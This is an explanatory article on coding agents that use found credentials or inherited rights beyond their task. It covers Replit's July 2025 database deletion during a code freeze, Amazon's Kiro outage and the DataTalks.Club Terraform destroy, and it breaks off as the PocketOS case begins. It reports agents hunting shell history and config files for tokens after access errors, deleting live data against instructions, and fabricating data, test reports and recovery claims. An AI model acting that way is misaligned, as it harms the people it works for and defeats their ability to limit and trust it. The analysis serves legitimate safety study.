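# Coding agents that use found credentials and elevated privileges beyond their assigned task

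## How a coding agent comes to hold the keys to a live system

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that reads files, runs commands and calls other services on the model's instructions to carry out a software task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, such as "find out why the login page is slow and fix it", and the agent works on it with little further help. It usually runs on the programmer's own machine, which holds passwords, access tokens and administrator rights. Since 2025, agents have several times used such access on a live system when the task did not call for it or the user had forbidden it. In an early and much-discussed case, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025.

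When a person uses found credentials or elevated privileges beyond their assigned task, the question under computer-crime law is whether they had authorization. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose drafters had human users in mind. Before asking the same question about an agent, it helps to know how the agent got its access, which usually happens without anyone deciding to grant it.

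### One working cycle

The model only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's agent turns that text into action. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the machine and the user's request. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

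Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of the request "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. No one specifies these steps in advance. If the second run also fails, the agent reads the new error and tries something else.

That persistence is most of what makes the product useful, but it also leads to the trouble with credentials. The model receives a server's refusal ("access denied") as a line of output, just as it would an error about a missing bracket. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an episode from the company's internal incident log in which an agent ran into a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking the user what to do, it began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens that might work.

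### Where the credentials lie

A credential is any secret that proves identity to a system: a password, a key, a token. Programs need them constantly. An application that reads from a database has to present a password, so somebody has to put the password where the application can get at it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, list the usual places in their catalogue of things an agent can do on a developer's machine, and anyone who has worked on an ageing project could add the old scripts:

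- Configuration files, often one named .env in the project folder, from which the application loads its settings and passwords when it starts.
- Environment variables, which are settings that the operating system hands to a program at launch.
- Saved logins. Once an engineer has logged in to a cloud provider from the command line, a file in the home folder or the system's keychain spares them from typing the password again. Keys for remote login lie nearby.
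- The shell history, a record of past commands. A password that someone once typed as part of a command is still there.
- Old scripts for backups or data transfers, with a token pasted into the text because that was quicker.

The agent can read all this because it runs as the user. According to Anthropic's guide, the agent can run any command the user could run, and *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes current coding agents in general as running with the developer's full privileges. A program also passes a copy of its environment variables to every program it starts, so cloud keys stored there reach every command the agent runs unless the agent is built to remove them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) includes this weakness in its survey of attacks on coding agents.

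Hiding secrets from an agent would often hinder its work. An agent repairing a broken database connection must read the file that defines the connection, and that file probably also contains the password. Once the agent has read the file, the password is part of the prompt and stays available for every later step.

Qu and colleagues also tested what agents do with such material. In one scenario, the user asks Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, to deploy a service to staging, the trial copy of a system. The researchers had planted an old database password in the shell history. The agent searched the history for the password, wrote it into a deployment file and ran the deployment, which succeeded. Across the thirty scenarios of this type, agents overstepped in 26.7% of runs under Claude Code, 16.7% under Codex CLI, 10.0% under the open-source agent OpenHands and 9.3% under Gemini CLI.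 The ranking deserves little weight, since each product ran with a different mix of models and the researchers had switched off the prompts that ask a user for confirmation. The more reliable finding is that agents overstepped under all four products, on requests with nothing malicious in them.

### What a service checks

Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguishes authentication from authorization. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, while to authorize is to grant that party access to something. The paper compares protection to a wall with a door and a guard, who has to recognise the visitor and know whether this visitor may come in.

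A token, a string that a program sends with a request, combines both checks into one. The service typically checks only whether the token is valid and whether its scope, the set of operations and systems it is good for, covers the request, not who sent the request or why. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a set of information under uniform protection to diamonds in a single vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them. A token's scope determines how much its holder can do, which may range from reading a single table of orders to deleting every server the company rents.

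How much that matters depends on which copy of the system the token reaches. Software teams commonly keep a production system, which customers use, and a staging system, a copy for testing changes first. A command that deletes a table might set the team back an afternoon in staging but can destroy customers' records in production, and one word in a settings file may determine which system it runs on. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before editing them so the user can undo the edits, but Anthropic's guide warns that these snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

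### Three ways of having access

Suppose Ana is an engineer at a company that sells concert tickets.

A developer asks her agent to correct some dates on the staging site and pastes in a token she made that morning for the staging database. The token is a credential given for the task, because she considered what access the job needed before providing it.

The next day Ana asks the agent why the servers are slow. She is logged in to the cloud provider as an administrator, and the agent runs under her account, so it inherits her rights and could delete a production server and build a new one. The company chose to give those rights to Ana, whom it trusts not to delete servers on a hunch, but it made no such decision about the agent. The provider's records would probably show the deletion as hers.

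Later she asks the agent to fix the image upload in staging, which fails with an access error. The agent searches the project, finds a token in a backup script that her colleague Ben wrote two years ago, and sends it to the storage service. The upload now works. The token is a found credential. It was meant for the nightly backup, and nobody ever considered whether an agent should have it. It may well work in production too.

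This distinction matters later because inherited rights come from a real permission, even if people can argue about what it covers. There is hardly any permission behind a found credential, unless leaving a token in a readable file counts as permission to use it.

In real projects, whether an agent should use a credential depends only partly on where the credential was stored. It also depends on what the agent does with it. Suppose a project keeps its database password in its .env file. When the agent runs the tests, the application loads the password as its developers intended, and few people would object. If the agent instead copies the password out of the file and connects to the database on its own to drop a table, it is using the password for something nobody set it up for.

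### Least privilege, and why agents seldom have it

Giving an agent more access than its task needs violates an old rule of security engineering, the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Under a companion rule, designers start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake then tends to block someone, who complains. If designers list prohibitions instead, a mistake lets someone through and may go unnoticed.

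Ana's administrator login breaks the first rule as soon as the agent starts, but people tolerate this for understandable reasons. An ordinary program does the same few things every night, so the permissions it needs can be listed in advance, whereas an agent's needs depend on the request and change as it discovers what is wrong. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) concludes that a single set of permissions wide enough for every task will often exceed what any particular task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers give agents a broad set of tools and credentials at the start because agents are meant to be flexible.

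The principle has not changed much in fifty years, though people now apply it task by task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's access fit its current task, and that any wider access require explicit authorization rather than come from permissions set at deployment. Ana's agent fails that test with both her login and Ben's token.

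### The confused deputy

The other old idea people apply here is the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, permission to write files in its system directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

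The compiler, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It was supposed to write the debugging output on the customer's authority, but it had no way to specify that, and the write succeeded through the compiler's own right to the directory. A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its own authority for a purpose for which that authority was not intended.

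Coding agents fit this description closely when an outsider misleads them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes the agent as having two masters, the person who installed it and whatever text it last retrieved. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can therefore use Ana's login through the agent.

A found credential fits the "confused deputy" pattern less well. The storage service does behave like Tymshare's operating system, in that it accepts a valid right even when the right is used for a purpose Ben never had in mind. But Ana's request was honest, so nobody misled the agent. The agent also went and got its authority, while the compiler already had its own. And the compiler could not choose which of its two authorities to use, whereas an agent that copies a token into a command has picked one, so "confused" seems the wrong word for it.

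The difference affects whether Hardy's fix works. He wanted programs to use capabilities, which are references that both name a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would then write the customer's output using only the capability the customer had supplied. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. An access token is already something like that ticket. Hardy's scheme works if programs receive capabilities only from people entitled to grant them, but an agent can find a token in an old script without any such person having given it to the agent.

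### Four questions for each episode

When someone gives an agent a credential for its task, an identifiable person has decided to grant the agent that access. When the agent inherits an engineer's rights, the decision was to give the engineer access, and when it uses a credential it found, the decision was perhaps only to give a script access.

Ana may have said "staging only", or may have thought the limit too obvious to state. Stating it can help. In 76 paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with GLM-4.6 on requests that differed only in whether they spelled out the permitted scope. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the scope was not spelled out, and never when it was. In their larger and more varied set of 500 scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points, so a clear instruction protects less than the first result suggests.

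A prompt instruction such as "Do not touch production" doesn't enforce a limit, because the agent may ignore it or lose it. Anthropic's guide warns that early instructions can drop out when a long conversation is condensed to save space. If the agent's token doesn't cover production, the attempt fails whatever the agent has read. Requiring human approval is stronger than an instruction but weaker than a restricted token, and people tire of reviewing requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see. In August 2026 the company changed the default on most of its plans so that an automated classifier, instead of the user, checks most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Outside testers did part of that work, but the summary of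 the results comes from Anthropic, which makes the product.

Ana can decide what happens on her laptop, but her employer owns the ticket database and another company owns the storage service. Saltzer and Schroeder call an act unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, who need not be the person at the keyboard. They note that the biggest complication is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

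## Replit, July 2025: a database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database. The agent had legitimate access because Replit had connected it to the database. Replit is a Californian company whose website lets people build software by describing what they want, a practice its followers call vibe coding. The agent writes the code, sets up the database and helps put the application online. Many customers are not programmers and have no reason to look at a connection setting.

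### Nine days in July

Jason Lemkin invests in software companies and founded SaaStr, a community for people who run such companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows his posts from 12 July, when he wrote that he had built a prototype on Replit in a few hours. By 17 July he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The application he was building held records of business executives and their companies.

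He also complained that the agent changed things he had not asked it to change, and he accused it of hiding bugs behind invented data and false test reports. He declared what he called a code and action freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without his explicit permission. In an 18 July post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he wrote that the agent had kept ignoring his freezes the previous day. He said that he and the agent had still rewritten the application's main pages by evening, but that the agent then deleted the production database.

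The deletion removed the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. When Lemkin looked into recovering them, the agent told him that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that every earlier version was gone. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked after all. According to SFist, Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the database. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, still lists the data loss as permanent.

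The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin said the data was real but the application was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. In *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, his company, SaaStr, gives a similar figure for the time spent building the application before the deletion. That reading makes more sense, since the data was recovered. The Stack regards the application as a pet project and doubts that "production" is the right word for it.

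### Which command ran, and with whose access

In a message shown in Lemkin's screenshots, the agent names the command as "npm run db:push". "npm run" runs the project script with the name that follows. By convention, a script called db:push changes the database's table structure to match the one described in the code. If the code no longer mentions a table, the script can delete that table and all its data. Programmers use such scripts freely on test databases, which hold no data they need to keep.

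heise online gives the script's name but not its contents, so what it did in Lemkin's project is an inference from the convention. The message is also odd in itself. The agent's stated reason for running the command was that the database already appeared empty. If it really was empty, something else had removed the records earlier. If a faulty query had merely returned nothing, the records were still there and the command may well have destroyed them. One of Lemkin's posts, quoted by The Register, doesn't settle it either, since in it he was still wondering whether Replit had deleted the database between two of his sessions. As The Stack points out, he never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

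Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post on 20 July that the company's agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database. The post did not name the command the agent used. Masad also promised a refund and, according to CPO Magazine, a postmortem. Replit's later changelogs and help pages describe its fixes but do not explain step by step how the deletion happened.

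The agent's access is much easier to establish. At the time, an ordinary Replit application used one database for previews, testing and live use. An application reaches its database through a connection string, a line of text that contains the address and password. The agent needed that string to build the application, and the same string opened the live records. SaaStr confirms that the agent had direct access to production during development sessions. Replit confirms in its current help page, *Development and production databases*, that development and production shared a database under its older system.

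The platform had given the agent write access so that it could do its job. The agent didn't need to search for a password, and nobody involved describes it doing so. It used neither a found credential nor rights inherited from an engineer.

Customers could easily miss what that access covered. SaaStr writes that it never occurred to its team that the preview and live versions would use the same database. Another user had asked on Replit's forum, in *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, how to keep updates from overwriting live data. Someone replied that separate databases would be the proper answer but that Replit did not directly allow them.

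The case belongs with the others because the agent still had its access after Lemkin had withdrawn his permission. It is as if Ana's staging token also opened the live ticket database, and she had told the agent to stop touching anything. The case also raises the question of whether computer-crime law covers a use that somebody has forbidden only in words. The United States Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States*.

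### A freeze with nothing behind it

Software companies declare code freezes when a failure would be especially costly, such as in the week before a big sale. To enforce a freeze, a company sets the server that stores its code to reject changes to the version used to build the live system, so an engineer who forgets about the freeze gets an error message. The company also stops the automatic release process and allows only a few named people to make exceptions in an emergency.

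Even a freeze of that kind mostly protects code. Someone with a database password and write access can still delete customer records during the freeze, unless an administrator has also made that access read-only. A code and action freeze like Lemkin's would have needed both measures.

Lemkin imposed the freeze only through written instructions, some in the chat and some in replit.md, an instruction file in the project. In that file, he had ruled out changes without explicit permission and asked to see every proposed change first. The database server did not enforce these instructions and accepted the same commands during the freeze as before it.

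According to SaaStr, Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change code during the freeze. The Register, however, quotes him using the same number in a video about a different problem, a set of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. Either way, another warning would only have added text to the prompt. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, then added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted.

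Replit's design made the freeze harder to follow than it had to be. SaaStr complains that users could only discuss plans with the agent in the same place where it could make changes. Lemkin kept talking to the agent during freezes, and on the day of the deletion he was using it to rewrite pages. The agent therefore had to work out from a long conversation which messages asked for changes. If the database had been locked, a wrong guess would have done no harm.

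### What the "confession" is worth

Most reports led with the agent's apology. Fortune put the phrase "catastrophic failure on my part" in its headline, and the explanation that the agent had "panicked" was widely repeated. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the question from Lemkin that prompted the apology: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained all the accusations, and the agent repeated them as a list of admissions. Lemkin then asked it to rate the severity of what it had done, and it answered 95 out of 100.

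A language model answers a question like that by generating text that fits the conversation so far, and some of that text may be accurate. If the record of earlier commands was still in the prompt, the model could copy the command's name from it, and Replit could check that name against its own logs. There is no comparable record of a motive. People often explain rash acts by saying "I panicked", so a model is likely to write that when someone demands an explanation, whatever led to the command. The model that answered may also not have been the one that deleted the database. heise online reports that Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, but does not say when.

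Parts of the agent's confession were false. It wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but SaaStr describes the project as nine days old. It also wrongly said that a rollback would not restore the database. Both errors made the damage sound worse than it was, so they are unlikely to have been an attempt to cover it up. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and The Stack found in the company's quick-start guide that a rollback also reverses database changes. On many other systems, restoring old code does not restore the data, so a model without the guide could easily get this wrong. Replit called the false claim about recovery a hallucination. The missing documentation does not explain the invented data and test reports, which are a separate complaint.

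The main claims therefore rest on quite different support:

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the live database | Lemkin, and Masad for Replit |
| The data came back | Lemkin and Replit |
| Lemkin had declared a freeze, and the agent repeatedly broke it | Lemkin; Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes in general terms |
| The agent invented data and test results | Lemkin |
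| The loss covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | The agent's message; SaaStr repeats the figures |
| The command was "npm run db:push" | The agent's message alone |
| The database looked empty beforehand, and the agent "panicked" | The agent's message alone |

Lemkin told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's claim that the data was gone.

### What Replit changed

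Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He said that over the weekend Replit had begun separating development databases from production databases, and that customers could already restore a whole project with one click. He also promised a mode for planning and chatting without risk to the code.

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation of development and production databases began as a test version in July 2025. Replit made a new database system the default for all new applications, according to its changelog of 5 December 2025. Replit's help page says the agent can now create and alter tables in the development database, but it can only read live data through a read-only copy and cannot change the production database. A command like the one in Lemkin's screenshots would now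 affect only the development data, whatever the prompt contained.

The agent's work can still affect live data when the user publishes a new version, because publishing carries over to the production database any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. The user has to read what they approve, because if they fail to confirm that a column was renamed, for instance, Replit treats it as deleted and its data is lost. Replit also warns that some older applications may still run on one shared database. Customers can also connect their own outside database, in which case the limits depend on the credential they supply.

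At the time of the deletion, a Replit rollback restored code and data together. According to Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, Replit loaded the saved version of the code and replaced the current database with a matching earlier branch. This is probably how Lemkin recovered his data, since his live and test data were in the same database. Today, according to Replit's *Data recovery* page, rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the production database. This is safer, but recovery is more complicated because live data needs a separate restore to a chosen point in time. Replit keeps seven days of history for such restores on its Core plan. The agent should now give better advice about recovery, because Replit announced in its changelog of 1 August 2025 that the agent could consult the company's documentation.

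Replit announced the planning mode in its changelog of 5 September 2025. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, described it at launch as a read-only relationship with the agent. It is hard to tell how strictly the mode now prevents changes, because two Replit help pages online in November 2026 disagreed. According to *Plan mode*, the user can turn on a switch and then ask questions without changes to code or data. According to *Plan vs build mode*, planning no longer needs a separate mode, and a user who wants a plan without any implementation should tell the agent so explicitly.

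Under the second description, users would be relying on a sentence in a chat, roughly as Lemkin was. Neither page explains whether Replit removes the agent's editing tools during planning or only tells it not to use them. Other products do the latter. Posit's *Plan Mode*, a guide to a different coding assistant, says the assistant can still edit files while planning and has only been told not to. On Replit's forum, in *Plan vs Build in the new Replit UI*, one user complains that the agent makes changes in plan mode, though nobody there verifies it. Even a strict planning mode would not be a freeze, since it lasts only until someone starts building again. SaaStr made the same objection when Replit first announced the mode.

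### A disobedient agent or a missing limit

Lemkin first interpreted the deletion as disobedience, and there are good reasons to agree. His instruction was clear, he had repeated it, and it was also written down in the project. A contractor who did the same thing with the database password would not be excused because the password still worked. By Lemkin's account, the agent also broke freezes before and after the deletion. A separate database does not stop an agent from ignoring a freeze or falsely reporting test results. If users can't rely on an agent to stop when they tell it to, restricting its access reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

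On the other reading, the fault lay in a platform that gave an unreliable component write access to live data and offered no way to revoke it. Masad's response supports this. He said the deletion should never have been possible, which is a remark about the system, and the first repair he announced was to the databases. Saltzer and Schroeder had advised fifty years earlier that systems should start from no access and add permissions. Lemkin's agent instead had full access and a list of prohibitions that the database could not check. This reading holds regardless of why the agent acted, whether it misread an empty result, lost track of the freeze or ran a routine script at the wrong moment.

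The Stack holds Lemkin partly to blame because he built on a system without a staging copy and believed the agent about the rollback instead of reading the manual. The criticism about the rollback is fair. Blaming him for the missing staging copy is harsh, because Replit was advertised as the safest place for vibe coding and, according to the forum, had no direct way to separate the databases.

The missing limit better explains the deletion, because only a limit would have saved the records however the agent behaved. Lemkin had mostly come to this view by 22 July, when he wrote that people who use AI agents must know exactly what data the agents can touch, "because they will touch it". The same limit would not have prevented the broken freezes. An agent on today's Replit can't write to the production database, but it can still rewrite the application in the workspace if it ignores an instruction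 to leave the code alone.

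## Amazon's Kiro and DataTalks.Club: agents running with an engineer's full rights

In two episodes from the winter of 2025–26, the agent inherited the rights of the engineer using it, whereas Replit had deliberately connected its agent to the customer's database. In December, one of Amazon's cloud services went down after engineers let the company's agent Kiro make changes. In February, Claude Code destroyed the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses. In both cases a person had let the agent go ahead, and neither agent is known to have bypassed a technical barrier or used a password it had found.

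### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers, storage and databases to other companies, sells the coding agent Kiro to customers and also uses it on its own systems. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes in mid-December and that a 13-hour interruption followed. GeekWire, a technology news site, published both their account and Amazon's response. Kiro had apparently determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and connections on which a service runs.

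Amazon confirms that the service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, and says the disruption affected one of its 39 geographic regions. GeekWire places that region in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and Amazon says no customer asked about the interruption. It calls the event brief but gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources. Amazon did not give a different figure in the post it wrote to correct the newspaper.

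The Financial Times also quoted a senior AWS employee who called two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim of a second AWS event was entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement seems to be partly about which division it belonged to.

Nobody has published what the engineers asked Kiro to do. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report but never released it. The public accounts mention only "certain changes" and an "issue" to resolve, which is too vague to establish that the deletion went beyond the task. The security blogger Michał Woźniak, in *Entirely Foreseeable AWS Outages*, infers that the engineer neither intended nor expected the deletion. The inference is plausible, since few people would knowingly accept a long outage to repair a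 spending dashboard.

### Could a human have done the same?

Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The spokesperson also said that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action. Amazon says the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or by hand. It says it has since added numerous safeguards, but names only mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon does not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

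Much of this defence holds up. AWS checks what a role permits, so it would have accepted the same commands from a person. In the ticket company example, Ana's administrator login gave her agent the same kind of power. If Amazon's description is right, the role was already too broad before Kiro used it, and a narrower one could have protected Cost Explorer from both the agent and the engineer. This fits what employees said, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. They said that AI tools receive the same permissions as the person using them, and that nobody had needed a second approval.

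But Amazon also concludes that AI was not the cause, and that doesn't follow. A role with broad permissions explains why a deletion was possible, but not why anyone chose to delete. Engineers can hold excessive permissions for years without deleting a live service, because they know that customers depend on it and that they will have to explain themselves afterwards. An agent's information about the system is limited to what its prompt contains, what it looks up and what its model learned in training. Rebuilding from scratch is a reasonable repair on a test system, and Woźniak accepts that it can sometimes be right in production, but often nobody has written down the facts that make it a bad idea in a particular case.

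An agent's speed makes this worse, because it can send commands one after another and leave a supervisor little time to react. A person deleting an environment by hand works through it piece by piece and may notice an alarm after the first server disappears. An ordinary script can delete things just as fast, but engineers can read and test its steps beforehand. Woźniak argues on these grounds against using agents to manage infrastructure at all, since the same request may produce different actions on different days.

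AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* draws a similar distinction for customers between traditional software, which executes deterministic instructions, and agents, which plan and carry out sequences of actions "at machine speed". AWS presents this difference as a reason to rethink security, which is hard to reconcile with treating Kiro as interchangeable with any other developer tool.

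Amazon also told the Financial Times, in a passage Woźniak quotes, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It may be right, but it gave no figures that would let an outsider check. In March 2026, after several disruptions in its retail business, Amazon said that only one of them was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code (Fortune, 2026). If the sources are right, the Kiro episode didn't involve AI-written code either, because the damage came from the agent's actions on a running system, not from faulty code.

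If Kiro asks for approval before every action by default, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had configured the agent not to ask. Amazon hasn't said which, but the senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" suggests that it wasn't asking. Amazon also hasn't said who set up the role. If an administrator had given the engineer more permissions than either of them realised, "user error" blames the engineer for using the role as it was set up.

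Amazon's later practice is more cautious than its reply. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the engineer on duty decides what to do about the findings. Having a person decide on the repair is a more useful protection than the high share of read-only calls, because a single call can delete a server.

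On 23 November 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for fewer (Observer, *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want*, 2026). AWS followed on 1 December with a service for giving agents their own identities (Kelly, *Trust and security top of mind*, 2026). As far as anyone has reported, Kiro never had more permissions than the engineer, so a rule that only capped an agent's rights at the employee's level would have allowed the deletion.

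### From a missing file to an empty website

Amazon has published almost nothing about what its engineers approved, but Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, has disclosed much more about his own case. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes the evening of 26 February 2026, and a later interview with him, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds several details about what he had told the agent.

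The incident involved Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems. An engineer describes the servers, networks and databases they want, and Terraform creates them and records them in a state file. The command "terraform plan" compares the engineer's description with the state file and the live system and lists the changes needed. "terraform apply" makes those changes, and "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed in the state file. With the wrong state file, Terraform can therefore be working from a badly inaccurate record of what exists or what belongs to the project.

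Grigorev teaches Terraform and used it to run the DataTalks.Club course platform on AWS. He wanted to add a second website for a new community, AI Shipping Labs. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he decided against it because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Work on the new site then used the same Terraform project as the live course platform.

He was also using a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. When Claude Code ran the plan, Terraform found no record of any existing system and proposed to create about a hundred resources. Grigorev had expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, which meant approving in advance whatever it ran, so it started applying the plan without asking him while he was still wondering about the number. By the time he stopped it, it had already created some of the duplicates.

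His instructions for the clean-up were much narrower. He told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to identify the new resources and delete only those. He told Rootly that he had also explicitly ordered it to show him the list first and not to touch production. In his own post, he recalls the agent reporting that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Neither account makes clear whether he saw a list.

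Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the missing state file, and moved it to his new one. Thinking the clean-up was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive to compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and the old state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing. Terraform's record now listed the live course platform.

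The agent was still working through the duplicates when it told Grigorev that it could not finish deleting them with the command-line tool. It said it would run "terraform destroy" instead, which would be cleaner and simpler. That made sense to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could presumably remove them. The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the live platform, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

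The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

### What exactly had he agreed to?

Grigorev gives two slightly different accounts of the last step. In his post, the agent announces that it will run "terraform destroy" and he doesn't stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests the command and he thinks, "Let's nuke it." Failing to stop a command is weaker consent than agreeing to it, but in both accounts he knew the agent was going to run it.

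Some readers had no sympathy for Grigorev. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* quotes Varunram Ganesh, another founder, who joked that a man had told Claude to destroy Terraform and then complained when it did. Grigorev says he told Claude Code during the clean-up to leave production alone, which the joke leaves out. An order like that limits what an agent may delete, and agreeing to a faster method doesn't lift the limit, so on this view Claude Code broke a standing instruction.

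The other view is that he accepted a specific command and the agent ran it. There is no sign that the agent recognised the course platform as production and deleted it anyway. Still, it had unpacked the archive itself, so its prompt probably still contained a record of that step. The agent could have checked the state file before destroying everything it listed, and a careful engineer with the same information would have done so.

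Grigorev blames himself, and Tom's Hardware also attributes the loss to improper supervision. But Grigorev told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file and then run the destroy command, because he knows exactly what that does. This complicates Amazon's argument. Grigorev had all the rights the agent had and could have typed the same command, but he would have known which state file was in the folder. Because he had delegated the work, he approved a command without knowing about the step that had made it dangerous.

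### Approving a command without seeing its effect

What "terraform destroy" deletes depends on a file rather than on the command itself, and that file had changed while Grigorev was busy with his old computer. Similarly, an engineer can learn little about what an AWS role allows without opening its settings and reading the permissions. In both episodes, somebody allowed an agent to do more than they realised. Lemkin, by contrast, had tried to withdraw permission during his freeze on Replit.

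Approval prompts offer limited protection because tired users click through them, and even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if the prompt shows only the command. Terraform normally lists the resources it is about to delete and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline records an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait. If he had read that list, he would have had a good chance of spotting the course database. For this kind of work, it is safer to require approval of the list of resources the agent will delete.

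It is harder to say whether these deletions were unauthorized. Saltzer and Schroeder judge this by the owner's wishes, and Grigorev plainly did not want to lose his students' work. But he owned the system, had given the agent his access and had let the command run. Amazon's engineers were also working on their employer's systems, with a role the company's controls allowed them to use. A test based on permissions would probably find neither case unauthorized.

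Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs every destructive command himself, and he keeps the state file in shared storage and some backups outside Terraform's control. He told Rootly that an agent ideally shouldn't be able to reach a production database at all, though he has kept everything in one AWS account because splitting it would be too much work for one person. He has also turned on deletion protection, which prevents the database from being deleted until someone turns the protection off. An agent with his full rights could still turn it off, but that would take a separate command that is clearly not part of removing duplicates.

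## PocketOS, April 2026: a token found in an unrelated file

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Grigorev and Amazon's engineers had let their agents work with their own permissions, but the PocketOS agent was working in staging, and nobody is known to have deliberately given it access to production. It searched the company's files, found a token stored for another purpose, and sent it to Railway, which hosted the database. Ana's agent did much the same with the token in Ben's backup script, though the outcome was better.

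### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway responded on its blog with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

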